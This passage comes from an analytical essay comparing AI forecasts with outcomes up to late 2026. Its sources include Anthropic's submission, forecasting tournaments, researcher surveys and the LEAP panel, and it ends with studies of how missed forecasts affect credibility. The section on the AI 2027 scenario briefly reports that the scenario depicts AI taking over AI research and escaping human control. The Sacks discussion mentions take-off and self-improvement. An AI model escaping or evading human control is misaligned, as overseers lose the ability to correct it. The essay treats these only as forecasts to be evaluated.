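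It also defined powerful AI in much more detail than Buchanan had defined AGI. Such a system would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering. It could use every interface available to a person doing digital work, and control laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections. It could also reason through complex tasks on its own for hours, days or even weeks.

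The date is less clear than the definition. "Could emerge as soon as" gives only the earliest possible time, so the sentence won't be false even if nothing has emerged by 2030. On its website, Anthropic summarised the same submission more boldly: "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". Readers will know by about the middle of 2027 whether that forecast was right. In the submission's introduction, Anthropic wrote without qualification that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which allows until January 2029. Officials who read different versions would get different impressions of how sure the company was.

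As of December 2026, parts of the definition have come true, including the part about mathematics, which may have done so ahead of schedule. Models can operate a computer with a mouse and keyboard, and companies have connected them to automated laboratories. For long tasks, Todd cites measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, showing that by April 2026 the best model could complete software tasks that take a skilled person three hours, with an 80% success rate. That length was rising quickly. It meets the "hours" in the definition but not the "weeks".

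Biology and engineering are harder to judge. A computer can check a proof overnight, but confirming a discovery in biology takes months of experiments, and the Nobel committee often waits decades before awarding a prize for one. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also seems to have allowed himself more leeway. In January 2026, according to Fortune, he expected Nobel-level research in multiple fields within two years, or by January 2028.

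Anthropic's forecast is on course if read generously, but undecided if read strictly. The submission also contains a projection that will be easier to check, which is that by 2027 training a single leading model would take computing clusters that draw about five gigawatts. Anthropic also wanted the country to build 50 gigawatts of new power by the same year, but that is a goal rather than a forecast.

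### Which way the errors ran

| Forecast | Due | Strict reading | Generous reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1965: machines able to do any human work | 1985 | False | False |
| Hinton, 2016: AI better than radiologists | 2021, perhaps 2026 | False | True for some images |
| Von der Leyen, May 2025: AI approaches human reasoning | End of 2026 | No agreed test | True |
| Buchanan, March 2025: something like AGI | March 2027 to January 2029 | Open | True |
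| Marcus, March 2025: almost no chance of AGI | March 2027 to March 2028 | Open | Open |
| Schmidt, April 2025: most programmers replaced | April 2026 | False | Partly true |
| Schmidt, July 2025: world-class AI mathematicians | Mid-2026 to mid-2027 | True for proving theorems | True |
| Anthropic, March 2025: powerful AI | Late 2026 or 2027 | Open | Partly true |

At least in mathematics, recent optimists have been about right about what AI can do, while sceptics expected slower progress than occurred. Optimists expected effects on jobs too soon, and sceptics were closer to the mark. Hinton and Schmidt both moved from a partly or wholly correct claim about capability to a wrong one about employment. Todd finds no large effect on employment or economic output so far, and notes that most forecasters expected none by now.

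Slow adoption can't be the whole reason. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year, sooner than forecasting panels had expected, so plenty of customers are paying for AI. But those customers haven't laid off enough staff to show up in national figures. Radiology may show why. AI took over some of radiologists' tasks, but demand for scans grew and hospitals hired more radiologists. That may not last if AI learns to do the remaining tasks too. In January 2026, Amodei predicted that AI would take over the work of all software developers within a year and that half of white-collar jobs would disappear within five. The first prediction has a few weeks left and will almost certainly fail if read as a claim about jobs, while the second runs until 2031.

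Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders say will happen in six months takes six to eighteen months. Extending the rule to longer forecasts is questionable, but doing so would put the arrival of the powerful AI that Anthropic has forecast between late 2026 and early 2030.

The successful forecasts of 2025 should not be counted as separate evidence that the optimists were right, because they came largely from the same few companies and depended on the same trend. Von der Leyen got her date from Amodei, Altman and Huang, Schmidt was repeating what he called a consensus in San Francisco, and Anthropic's submission refers readers to an essay by Amodei. One unexpected development in the laboratories could therefore have made all these forecasts wrong.

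## How well have surveys and forecasting tournaments predicted AI progress?

Officials choose their own questions, which makes their records hard to compare, but surveys and forecasting tournaments put the same questions to many people.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock helped to found, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either superforecasters, chosen for their outstanding scores in earlier tournaments, or experts in fields such as AI, climate change and nuclear weapons. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy, to see whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes.

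Four of these concerned well-known AI tests. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to what actually happened, with figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
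| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were also wrong, but by less than the superforecasters. All four results depended on how fast language models improved, so they weren't independent. If they are counted as a single surprise, the experts' forecasts made it two to four times as likely as the superforecasters' did. If the results had been independent, that ratio would be about 65.

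Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate than the superforecasters on AI and less accurate on climate. The experts in the two fields were different people, but perhaps people who work on a technology tend to be optimistic about it. If so, the AI experts' better result was partly luck.

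Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, where such rules are hard to beat. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but not enough to beat the trend rule.

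### Good scores and the end of the world

The participants also estimated the risk of various catastrophes by 2100. Waiting for the outcomes would take too long, so the organisers hoped that accuracy on the early questions would help show whom to believe. For example, if the most accurate people had mostly given low estimates of the danger from AI, that would have been a reason to worry less. But the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk were all close to zero.

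A government can't settle the argument about extinction risk from AI by deferring to whichever group has forecast AI progress most accurately so far. The superforecasters' record doesn't justify believing that the risk is tiny, and smaller errors on benchmark forecasts don't show that an AI expert's forecasts for 2100 are reliable.

The tournament doesn't show that short-run skill is useless for judging long-run risk, because participants differed so little in accuracy that there wasn't much variation in skill to correlate with anything. Only a few of the 38 questions were about AI. More of the tournament's questions fall due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The two groups' Brier scores on the question will be almost the same unless he has, in which case the superforecasters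 will have been much further off.

### What AI researchers expected

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has asked AI researchers several times to predict when AI will reach various milestones. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes its October 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. Their median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), this was 13 years earlier than the median in the previous survey, conducted about a year before.

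The researchers also estimated when labour would be fully automated, a question about whole occupations instead of tasks. Their median date moved from 2164 to 2116, which is 69 years after their date for tasks. This gap is strange, because a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. AI Impacts notes that the two questions have always produced very different answers. An official could correctly quote either date as what AI researchers expect.

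The 13-year shift is also hard to interpret. AI Impacts recruited about 700 people from two conferences in 2022 but drew on six publication venues in 2023, so some of the change may come from asking different people. If most of it came from people changing their minds, the earlier forecasts can't have been very firm.

In its next survey, in December 2024, the group asked when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. Todd reports that the median answer from over 1,000 researchers was about 2054. Claude settled the Jacobian conjecture in July 2026, and in September OpenAI's AI seems to have solved Navier–Stokes, a Millennium Prize Problem, though that proof still awaits formal validation.

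A median of 2054 allows an even chance of an earlier arrival, so an early arrival doesn't by itself refute it. But the researchers must have put very little probability on the first two years, and that counts against them. If they thought the chance was the same every year, a median thirty years away implies a chance of less than 5% by the end of 2026. Presumably most of them would have given an even lower figure, since they expected AI to improve over time.

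### The standing panel

AI changes too fast for a survey every year or two to keep up. In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks the same people new questions roughly once a month. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers collected that August and September from 277 experts (63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks), 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

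*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert in that round gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. If the Navier–Stokes proof holds up, this happened fourteen years before the deadline, yet the 60% forecast will receive a Brier penalty of only 0.16. The panellists also gave a probability for 2027, which is a much better test of whether they anticipated this. Todd's own answer for 2027 was 7%.

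Only some of LEAP's short-range questions have reached their deadlines. Most panellists expected people to be using AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Several questions about the end of 2026 are also nearly settled. In the spring of 2026, the panel forecast the longest software task that any model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, with length measured by the time a skilled person needs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, made when the record was an hour and a half. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

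The same update, published in June, contains the panel's date for AGI, here meaning affordable AI that outperforms strong professionals at almost all non-physical work. The median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. But these years apply only if AGI exists before 2100, to which the panellists gave an 80% chance. Allowing for the other 20%, the experts' numbers imply about a 40% chance by 2050, and even odds only in the late 2050s. (This is rough, because medians from separate questions don't combine exactly.)

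The panellists were also forecasting what other panellists would say, since AGI counts as having arrived when more than half of them agree that it has. The institute misdescribed the answers to a similar question in its first report, which gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The experts had estimated what share of the panel would choose that description. If they were all certain that exactly 23% would choose it, the chance of a majority for "rapid" would be zero. The institute corrected the wording after readers objected, as the discussion under *Introducing LEAP* (2025) records.

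LEAP is most useful for seeing whether forecasters change their minds, because it surveys the same people repeatedly. In mid-2025 and again in the spring of 2026, panellists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale invented by the statistician Nate Silver, where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters now give earlier dates than the experts for AGI and for AI that can do eight-hour software tasks (2028 against 2030).

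### Was everyone too slow?

Todd thinks that almost everyone underestimated AI progress over the eighteen months to October 2026. In his view, superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

Todd judged himself on some informal numbers from his March 2025 article and on five forecasts he made after joining LEAP that August. His biggest miss was on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. He expected AI to solve 32% of them by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI had solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he expected 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast, but AI reached 53% a year early. The other three outcomes fell within his ranges.

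Todd compared forecasts with results before the forecasts were due, which makes forecasters look more prone to underestimating progress than they were. If someone predicts that a record score will reach 32% by December 2026 and it reaches 40% a year early, the forecast is already wrong, because a record can't go back down. But a forecast of overly fast progress can't be proved wrong until its deadline. Early comparisons therefore catch a larger share of underestimates than of overestimates. For example, Todd's own estimate that the leading companies' annual rate of revenue would be $225 billion at the end of 2026 may prove too high, as he says, but it didn't count as a miss in October.

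His choice of questions matters less than this, since LEAP wrote the formal ones. Company leaders are harder to rank because they mostly made remarks rather than numerical forecasts, and someone has to choose which remarks to count. Counting Amodei's prediction that AI would take over software developers' work within a year would make the leaders seem to have overestimated the speed of progress greatly rather than slightly.

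Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that 421 people answered a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, around the start of 2025. This group did better than Todd's "almost everyone" would suggest.

| Measure, end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
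| SWE-bench Verified, repairing real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer security contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple jobs on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annual rate of revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The AI Digest's respondents predicted the FrontierMath result almost exactly, about a year ahead. Seven or eight months after them, with more evidence, Todd and most of the LEAP panel gave lower forecasts, even though their target date was a year later. The AI Digest's respondents weren't typical, though. The website had found most of them through its newsletter and posts on X, and half of the respondents expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. So Todd is right about the panels of experts and superforecasters that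 governments are likely to consult, but not about these enthusiasts.

Even the enthusiasts expected only about half the revenue that the companies earned. Among them, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored slightly worse than those who expected them later, though the difference could easily be due to chance. As in the 2022 tournament, how well people forecast the next year doesn't show whose long-range view to adopt.

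### The record of AI 2027

The best-known forecast of fast AI progress is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small research group. It describes month by month how AI might take over AI research, improve very quickly and escape human control. Many readers considered it far-fetched, but according to Todd, events have moved 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, an event that the scenario places 18 months after publication would happen after 20 to 26 months.

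The estimate of 70 to 90% is the scenario team's own, however, and it depends on a judgement about how to average a benchmark score with a political event. The scenario's revenue forecast is easy to check, and it was too low, even though people had criticised the scenario as too fast. The forecast had the largest AI company's revenue running at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

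*AI 2027* presented the year its writers thought most likely, which isn't the same as their median. If a project will most likely take two years but could take twenty, the median is later than two. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and then earlier again in 2026. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved them slightly earlier still. The most important part of the scenario, runaway AI improvement, isn't due until 2027, and being nearly on schedule for the first eighteen months is only modest evidence that it will happen.

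### Jobs and output

The forecasts that AI would have no large effect on employment or output by now have been correct. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). Although 69% of the firms were using AI, nine in ten executives said it had made no difference to their firm's employment or productivity over the past three years. Executives who used AI themselves averaged an hour and a half a week.

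This success deserves less credit than it may seem to, because a person can predict that nothing much will change without understanding AI. Individual forecasters failed to beat that rule in 2022, but it will stop working without warning if AI starts to replace workers in large numbers. The executives expect AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three years and raise productivity by 1.4%, while employees expect it to raise employment by 0.5%. The survey came out in February 2026, before the year's results in mathematics, so both groups might answer differently today.

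A superforecaster also made a reasonable argument for small effects in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He compares AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges, because the ability builds up quickly but using it means dealing with each city and set of regulations in turn.

### Why the forecasts were slow

Todd blames two mistakes of his own. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether this would last. He often put his forecast halfway between the old pace and the new one, but the faster pace continued. That was a sensible hedge, and it would have looked wise if progress had slowed.

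Todd's other mistake was to treat a rise in score from 2% to 4% as a gain of just two points. Test scores tend to follow an S-curve, rising slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near 100%. Suppose a model solves 2% of the problems and its odds of solving one double every few months. Its score first rises to 4%. After seven doublings, a straight line through those two scores would predict about 16%, but the actual score would be 72%. In terms of odds, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to nearly 20%.

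Knowing that benchmark scores tend to follow an S-curve doesn't tell forecasters where the curve will flatten. Some respondents to the AI Digest survey argued that SWE-bench Verified was on the steep part of the curve and would soon be near its ceiling, but the median forecast of 88% was too high. On Cybench, the median was 20 points too low. Epoch AI suspects that many people ignored the trend and reasoned only that the tasks were hard. Others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores for hacking.

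Another cause was that people expected success in mathematics and code to mean little elsewhere. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* explains that companies had been training models on problems with checkable answers, and enthusiasts hoped the improvement would spread to messier work. During 2025 it became clear that this mostly hadn't happened, and many forecasters predicted slower progress. This was a good reason to expect less from AI in offices, but not in mathematics, where answers can be checked. Todd made a related error in thinking there might be a wide gap in mathematics between answering hard questions that someone had already solved and having a new idea.

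Forecasters have also predicted when AI would match them. Silver said AI would take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, and the economist Tyler Cowen said one to two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*. Cowen was much closer. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the institute announced in July 2026 that AI had probably matched skilled forecasters on the institute's own test. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found that a team of ten professionals at Metaculus still beat the ten best AI programs, but by only 0.26 points a question, down from 20 in the spring of 2025 and far too little to rule out chance. People still took the top four individual places.

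## What happens to a forecaster's credibility after a miss?

Fifteen months after the first Soviet atomic test, the CIA broke up its Office of Reports and Estimates, which had been responsible for forecasting the test and had expected it in mid-1953. Officials gave many reasons, but Steury ranks the missed forecast first among the specific ones. The breakup is not clear evidence of accountability for that miss, because the office was already in trouble. It had been through a series of hostile investigations, one of which criticised its scientific intelligence months before the test, and in June 1950 it failed to foresee the Korean War.

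The office also became isolated in the late 1940s because it kept telling the government that Soviet moves, however menacing, were unlikely to lead to an attack on the West. Few people in Washington wanted to hear this, but later research has vindicated the judgement, which probably mattered more than the date of the bomb.

The CIA may have punished the wrong people. In Steury's notes, the last forecast before the test has the file number of the Office of Scientific Intelligence, a newer part of the agency that survived the reorganisation. Its head, Willard Machle, complained to the CIA's director in September 1949 of "the almost total failure of conventional intelligence", by which he meant the estimates of Soviet uranium that relied on prewar geology. None of the other agencies that had agreed with the CIA's dates had to close an office over the mistake.

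Individual forecasters faced milder consequences. General Groves, who had told senators that the Soviets would need 15 to 20 years to build a bomb, retired from the Army in February 1948 and was working for the office-machine company Remington Rand when they tested one. Arthur Compton, who wouldn't have been surprised if the Soviets had taken until 1970, continued to run Washington University in St. Louis. Henry Lowenhaupt, one of the CIA's atomic analysts, was still writing about the episode for the agency's journal in 1973.

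The government withdrew Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance after hearings in 1954, but the charges concerned his communist associations and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb, not his forecast. He called the forecast "a bad guess" at the hearings. Gordin describes him as hanging his head over it, which is more contrition than most of the other forecasters showed in public.

In this case, the miss hurt an institution more than it hurt the individuals. This is only one case, but there is reason to expect the same in others, because a forecaster has often left the job by the time a long-range forecast falls due. Andrew von Eschenbach, who set the goal of ending suffering and death from cancer by 2015, left the National Cancer Institute in 2006 to run the Food and Drug Administration, leaving the institute to answer for the goal in 2015.

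### How much trust a miss costs

Cases like these can't show how much trust people lose because of the miss itself. Jenkins, Harris and Lark tried to measure this in *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, using invented experts. They gave 291 people a volcanologist's forecast about whether lava from an erupting volcano would flow 3.5 kilometres. Some read that this was "unlikely", others that it had a "20% likelihood", and the rest read both the word and the number, in one order or the other. Participants rated the expert's knowledge and trustworthiness from 1 to 5, learned that the lava had flowed that far, and rated the expert again.

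The expert lost credibility in every version, most after "unlikely" and least after the number alone. Adding "(20% likelihood)" after the word didn't help much. In a second experiment, 243 people read about a flood or a forest fire. The expert again lost the most credibility after "unlikely", while a range of 10–30% limited the loss about as well as a single figure of 20%. In a third experiment, with 246 people, the width of the range made no reliable difference.

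The forecast in these stories may have been sound. Jenkins and colleagues suggest that "unlikely" draws attention to the chance that the event won't happen, so the forecast seems contradicted when it does. A number has less of this effect, but the outcome still influences how people judge the expert. In the third experiment, where everyone saw numbers, the less numerate participants rated the expert about one point lower after the fire.

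Wording also changed opinions more than behaviour. It had a large effect on how correct people thought the forecast was and a smaller one on their trust in the expert. When the expert made the same forecast again two years later in the story, the earlier wording had no detectable overall effect on whether people would evacuate a city or how much they would pay for insurance. An adviser who mainly wants people to heed the next forecast therefore has less to gain from using numbers than one would expect from the credibility ratings.

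Giving a percentage instead of a word helps a forecaster's credibility when an event forecast as unlikely happens. If the event doesn't happen, people give the forecaster more credit for having used the word. If an event forecast as likely doesn't happen, the wording makes no difference. Homi Bhabha's forecast of fusion power and Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that radiologists would become redundant failed in this last way, so a percentage probably wouldn't have helped either man's reputation. It might have helped Oppenheimer, who had written that the Soviets would have no bomb for a long time. If he had put the chance of a test by 1950 at 15%, he would have had a better answer in 1954.

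The experiments also leave out much of what happens to a public forecaster. Participants learned the outcome within minutes, had never heard of the expert before, and had no newspaper or rival interpreting the mistake for them.

### Repeated false alarms

Trust may depend more on a run of errors than on a single one. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, had students play a company keeping a town's roads free of ice. PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015) gives the details. The 354 players paid $1,000 a night to salt the roads, and a freeze on unsalted roads cost them $5,000. At these prices, salting is worthwhile whenever the chance of a freeze is above 20%, so even the best possible advice to salt will usually prove unnecessary. A computer aid following that rule recommended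 salting 45 times, and there was no freeze on 29 of those nights (64%).

The researchers then made the aid recommend salt more readily for some players, so that 38 of its 56 recommendations (68%) were false alarms. These players trusted it less, followed it less often and made worse decisions. The effect was moderate, and some of the distrust was deserved, because this version of the aid recommended salt on nights when it wasn't worth the money.

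Making the aid warn slightly less often than the best rule had no significant benefit, and making it warn much less often led to worse decisions. Showing the probability of a freeze next to the advice worked better. Players then followed the aid more and made better decisions, although their average trust rose only from about 2.5 to 2.7 on a six-point scale.

Lost trust was also slow to return. In an earlier run of the salting game, players gave a spell of fairly accurate forecasts an average trust rating of 2.9 out of 5 when it came first, but only 2.4 when it followed a spell of bad forecasts.

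People seem to react similarly to real warnings. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) used a survey of tornado-prone parts of the United States, which drew 4,006 respondents in September 2012, according to an earlier conference summary by Ripberger and colleagues. People who thought the warnings were accurate trusted the National Weather Service more, and people who trusted it were more likely to say they would take shelter. Their impressions of accuracy partly reflected what had happened where they lived. But some of the link between perceived accuracy and trust may run the other way, since people who already trust the weather service may forget its mistakes. People who say they would take shelter also may not do so.

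Casualty figures avoid the second problem. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* compares tornadoes in areas with different shares of false alarms and estimates that expected deaths rise by 12–29% for each standard deviation increase in that share. The effect is large, but its cause is uncertain, because residents often have little idea how frequent false alarms are in their own county, and places with many false alarms may differ in other ways.

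The effect of a miss on credibility depends largely on how often people see the forecaster tested. Players of the salting game see dozens of outcomes, and residents of Oklahoma hear many tornado warnings from the same agency. Someone who forecasts a technology 20 years ahead may be tested only once in a career. People then can't learn that forecaster's error rate, and they tend to judge the forecaster by the forecasts they remember from other people on the same subject.

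### Paying for other people's misses

This is the worry of Rode and Fischbeck (2021), in *Apocalypse now?*, who studied dated forecasts of climate catastrophe. *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), a summary from Carnegie Mellon University, where both work, says that they collected 79 such forecasts going back to 1970. By the end of 2020, 48 had passed their dates, and all 48 were wrong. The forecasts made before 2000 put the catastrophe 22 years away on average, and the later ones 21 years away. (Armstrong and Sotala found much the same habit among forecasters of human-level AI.)

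Every expired forecast of the end of the world in the collection was wrong. This is weaker evidence against the forecasters than it seems, because nobody would have survived to record a correct forecast. It is more informative that about 43% of the forecasts didn't mention any uncertainty about the date. Scientists mentioned it in 81% of their forecasts, and non-scientists in fewer than half of theirs. Forecasts that didn't mention it got more search results, so the people the public heard most were often the least qualified.

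Rode and Fischbeck argue that repeated failures undermine trust in climate science, including the parts that have held up well, but they didn't measure whether people who saw a forecast fail came to trust scientists less. Their data show only which forecasts failed and which were visible. The tornado and road-salt results make such an effect plausible, though people in those cases were judging the source that had made the mistakes. In climate science, a biologist who carefully forecasts sea level would lose trust because of other people's failed forecasts, such as those of Prince Charles, whom Rode names as a repeat offender.

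Their advice is to make small, frequent predictions first, so that people have reason to believe the big ones. This would probably earn trust, but the trust might be misplaced, because short-range accuracy had little to do with views on long-run risk in the 2022 tournament. A climate scientist who is excellent at forecasting next year's sea ice may know little about how governments will behave in a famine.

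### Excuses, good and bad

Forecasters rarely accept that they have missed. Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes how political experts reacted when events went against them. They said, among other things, that the timing was off, that it was a close call or that they had bad luck, according to a summary by CXO Advisory, an investment research site. The economist Jason Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, adds another defence, "I made the right mistake", meaning it was better to err on the safe side. Collins notes that experts who had started out confident in their own forecasts ended up sounding like radical sceptics about forecasting in general.

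Any of these defences can be fair. Being right but early is a good excuse if the event eventually happens and nobody had to act by the original date. It's a poor one for Hinton, because a student choosing a medical career in 2016 needed the date to be right. Forecasters can also repeat the excuse indefinitely, as a believer in fusion power could have done every year since 1975. A forecaster who says only the timing was wrong should therefore give a new date and say when they would abandon the forecast.

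Forecasters who defend a miss by saying that the outcome they predicted nearly happened need independent evidence that it did. Hillary Clinton lost the 2016 election by fewer than 80,000 votes across three states. That is a reasonable defence for FiveThirtyEight, which had given her a 72% chance of winning, but a much weaker one for the Princeton Election Consortium, which had given her 99%. Someone who is 99% sure of a result usually also expects a clear margin, so the close result counts against them.

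The experts also applied this defence selectively. Collins reports that almost none of them wanted to excuse rivals whose predictions had narrowly failed. Tetlock (1998), in *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, had already found that experts, especially those who most disliked ambiguity, rejected claims that history had nearly gone another way when those claims threatened their theories. They found such claims convincing when their own forecasts failed. A simple check is whether the forecaster will also give up credit for successes that nearly failed.

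Forecasters can legitimately defend a miss as "the right mistake" if the opposite error would have been much more harmful and they said beforehand that they were leaning one way for that reason. The road-salt aid made the right mistake 29 times. But this leaning should go into the advice, not the stated probability. An adviser who believes the probability is 20% but says "70%" to get people to act has given a false forecast, whatever happens next. A calibrated forecaster will sometimes miss through bad luck, but only a long record can show that luck was the reason.

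Tetlock tested whether the defences could explain the poor results of his worst group, the "hedgehogs", who interpret everything through one big idea. He adjusted the scoring to give them credit for these defences, but this didn't close the gap between them and the more eclectic "foxes". A public figure who has made only three or four forecasts can't be tested this way, and so can still use the same defences.

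### Why reputation can distort a forecast

The discussion so far has assumed that forecasters say what they believe, but they may change their forecasts if they expect an audience to judge them. In *The strategy of professional forecasting* (2006), the economists Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen found that concern for reputation can push forecasters in opposite directions, depending on how they are judged.

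Suppose most people expect some technology in 2040, but a forecaster has private evidence pointing to 2030 and thinks the evidence and the consensus deserve equal weight. The honest forecast is 2035. Suppose also that the audience assumes everyone is honest, infers each forecaster's evidence from their forecast, and admires those whose evidence turns out to be close to the truth. The forecaster expects the truth to be around 2035, and so wants to seem to have evidence for 2035. An honest person with that evidence would say 2037 or 2038, halfway between 2035 and the consensus. The forecaster therefore says the same, giving a forecast closer to the consensus than the honest one.

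A shrewd audience will notice this bias and correct for it. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that the forecaster then can't convincingly convey an exact figure, only something coarser, such as "sooner than most people think". The resulting forecasts are unbiased but vague. This may be one reason advisers say "the next couple of years", though they may also just not know.

The incentive reverses if the forecasters are in a contest that only the closest one wins. If many rivals predict dates between 2035 and 2040, anyone who joins them will win only if the event falls in the narrow gap between their date and their neighbours'. A forecaster may have a better chance of winning with 2031, even if 2035 is likelier, because no rival has predicted a date that early.

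An official whose career depends on looking competent is probably closer to the first situation, and a commentator or company founder to the second. Neither version of the model includes rewards that arrive before the outcome, such as the extra attention that Rode and Fischbeck found for forecasts without uncertainty. Someone who wants immediate publicity has a reason to make extreme forecasts even if nobody checks them later.

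This makes punishing forecasters for misses a risky form of accountability. If a ministry dismisses advisers after one conspicuous error, the rest will learn to keep to the consensus even when it is wrong, as it was among the American agencies about 1953. Promoting whoever predicted the last surprise will encourage more advisers to gamble on bold forecasts.

### "The Doomer narratives were wrong"

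Rivals can also use a claimed miss politically, even before the forecast has failed. On 9 August 2025 David Sacks, a technology investor and then the White House's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that "The Doomer narratives were wrong". "Doomer" is an unfriendly name for someone who thinks AI may well cause a catastrophe. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reprints the whole post.

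According to Sacks, the doomers had predicted a "rapid take-off", in which the leading AI model would improve itself, leave its rivals far behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. He named no one who had predicted this and gave no date for it. His evidence was that the leading models scored about the same on tests and kept overtaking each other. This is good evidence that no take-off had happened by August 2025, but it refutes only people who had predicted one by then.

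Sacks treated forecasters with different views as one group with one failed prediction. *AI 2027*, the best-known forecast of a take-off, doesn't place one before 2027. In its story for early 2026, several competing public models have caught up with one of the leading company's earlier systems, so close competition in 2025 didn't contradict it. Sacks's description fits Eliezer Yudkowsky better. Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the danger, argued in 2008 that a single project might suddenly pull far ahead, though he didn't say when. Years of close competition are some evidence against that view. But Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, argued in 2018 that progress would be more gradual, with competitors close behind.

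Sacks did the same with employment, writing that "apocalyptic predictions of job loss are as overhyped as AGI itself". Dario Amodei had warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, answered Sacks with a survey that showed layoffs up 140% in July 2025, nearly half of them connected to AI and "technological updates". One month's layoffs couldn't settle a forecast that runs until 2030 either.

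Sacks's own assessment has held up fairly well on competition and jobs. As of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models near the front, and no company is far ahead. Open-source models, which customers can download and adapt, have the major role he expected, although the best are Chinese and he had hoped for more American ones. AI still hasn't had a large effect on national employment figures.

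Sacks's dismissal of AGI as overhyped looks much worse after the mathematical results of 2026. He had stressed that people must prompt models heavily and verify what they produce. Models now work for hours on their own, and a computer can check many of their proofs. AI also writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. This is a step towards the self-improvement whose absence he had treated as a refutation, though it isn't a take-off.

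The post did contain a hedge, which Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* quoted: "The AI race is highly dynamic so this could change." Read with that hedge, the post was a mostly accurate description of the market in August 2025 rather than an announcement, in some cases years early, that other people's forecasts had failed. Sacks attached no dates or probabilities to his own expectations, so nobody will be able to show that they failed.

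## How should a warning be judged when the harm does not come?

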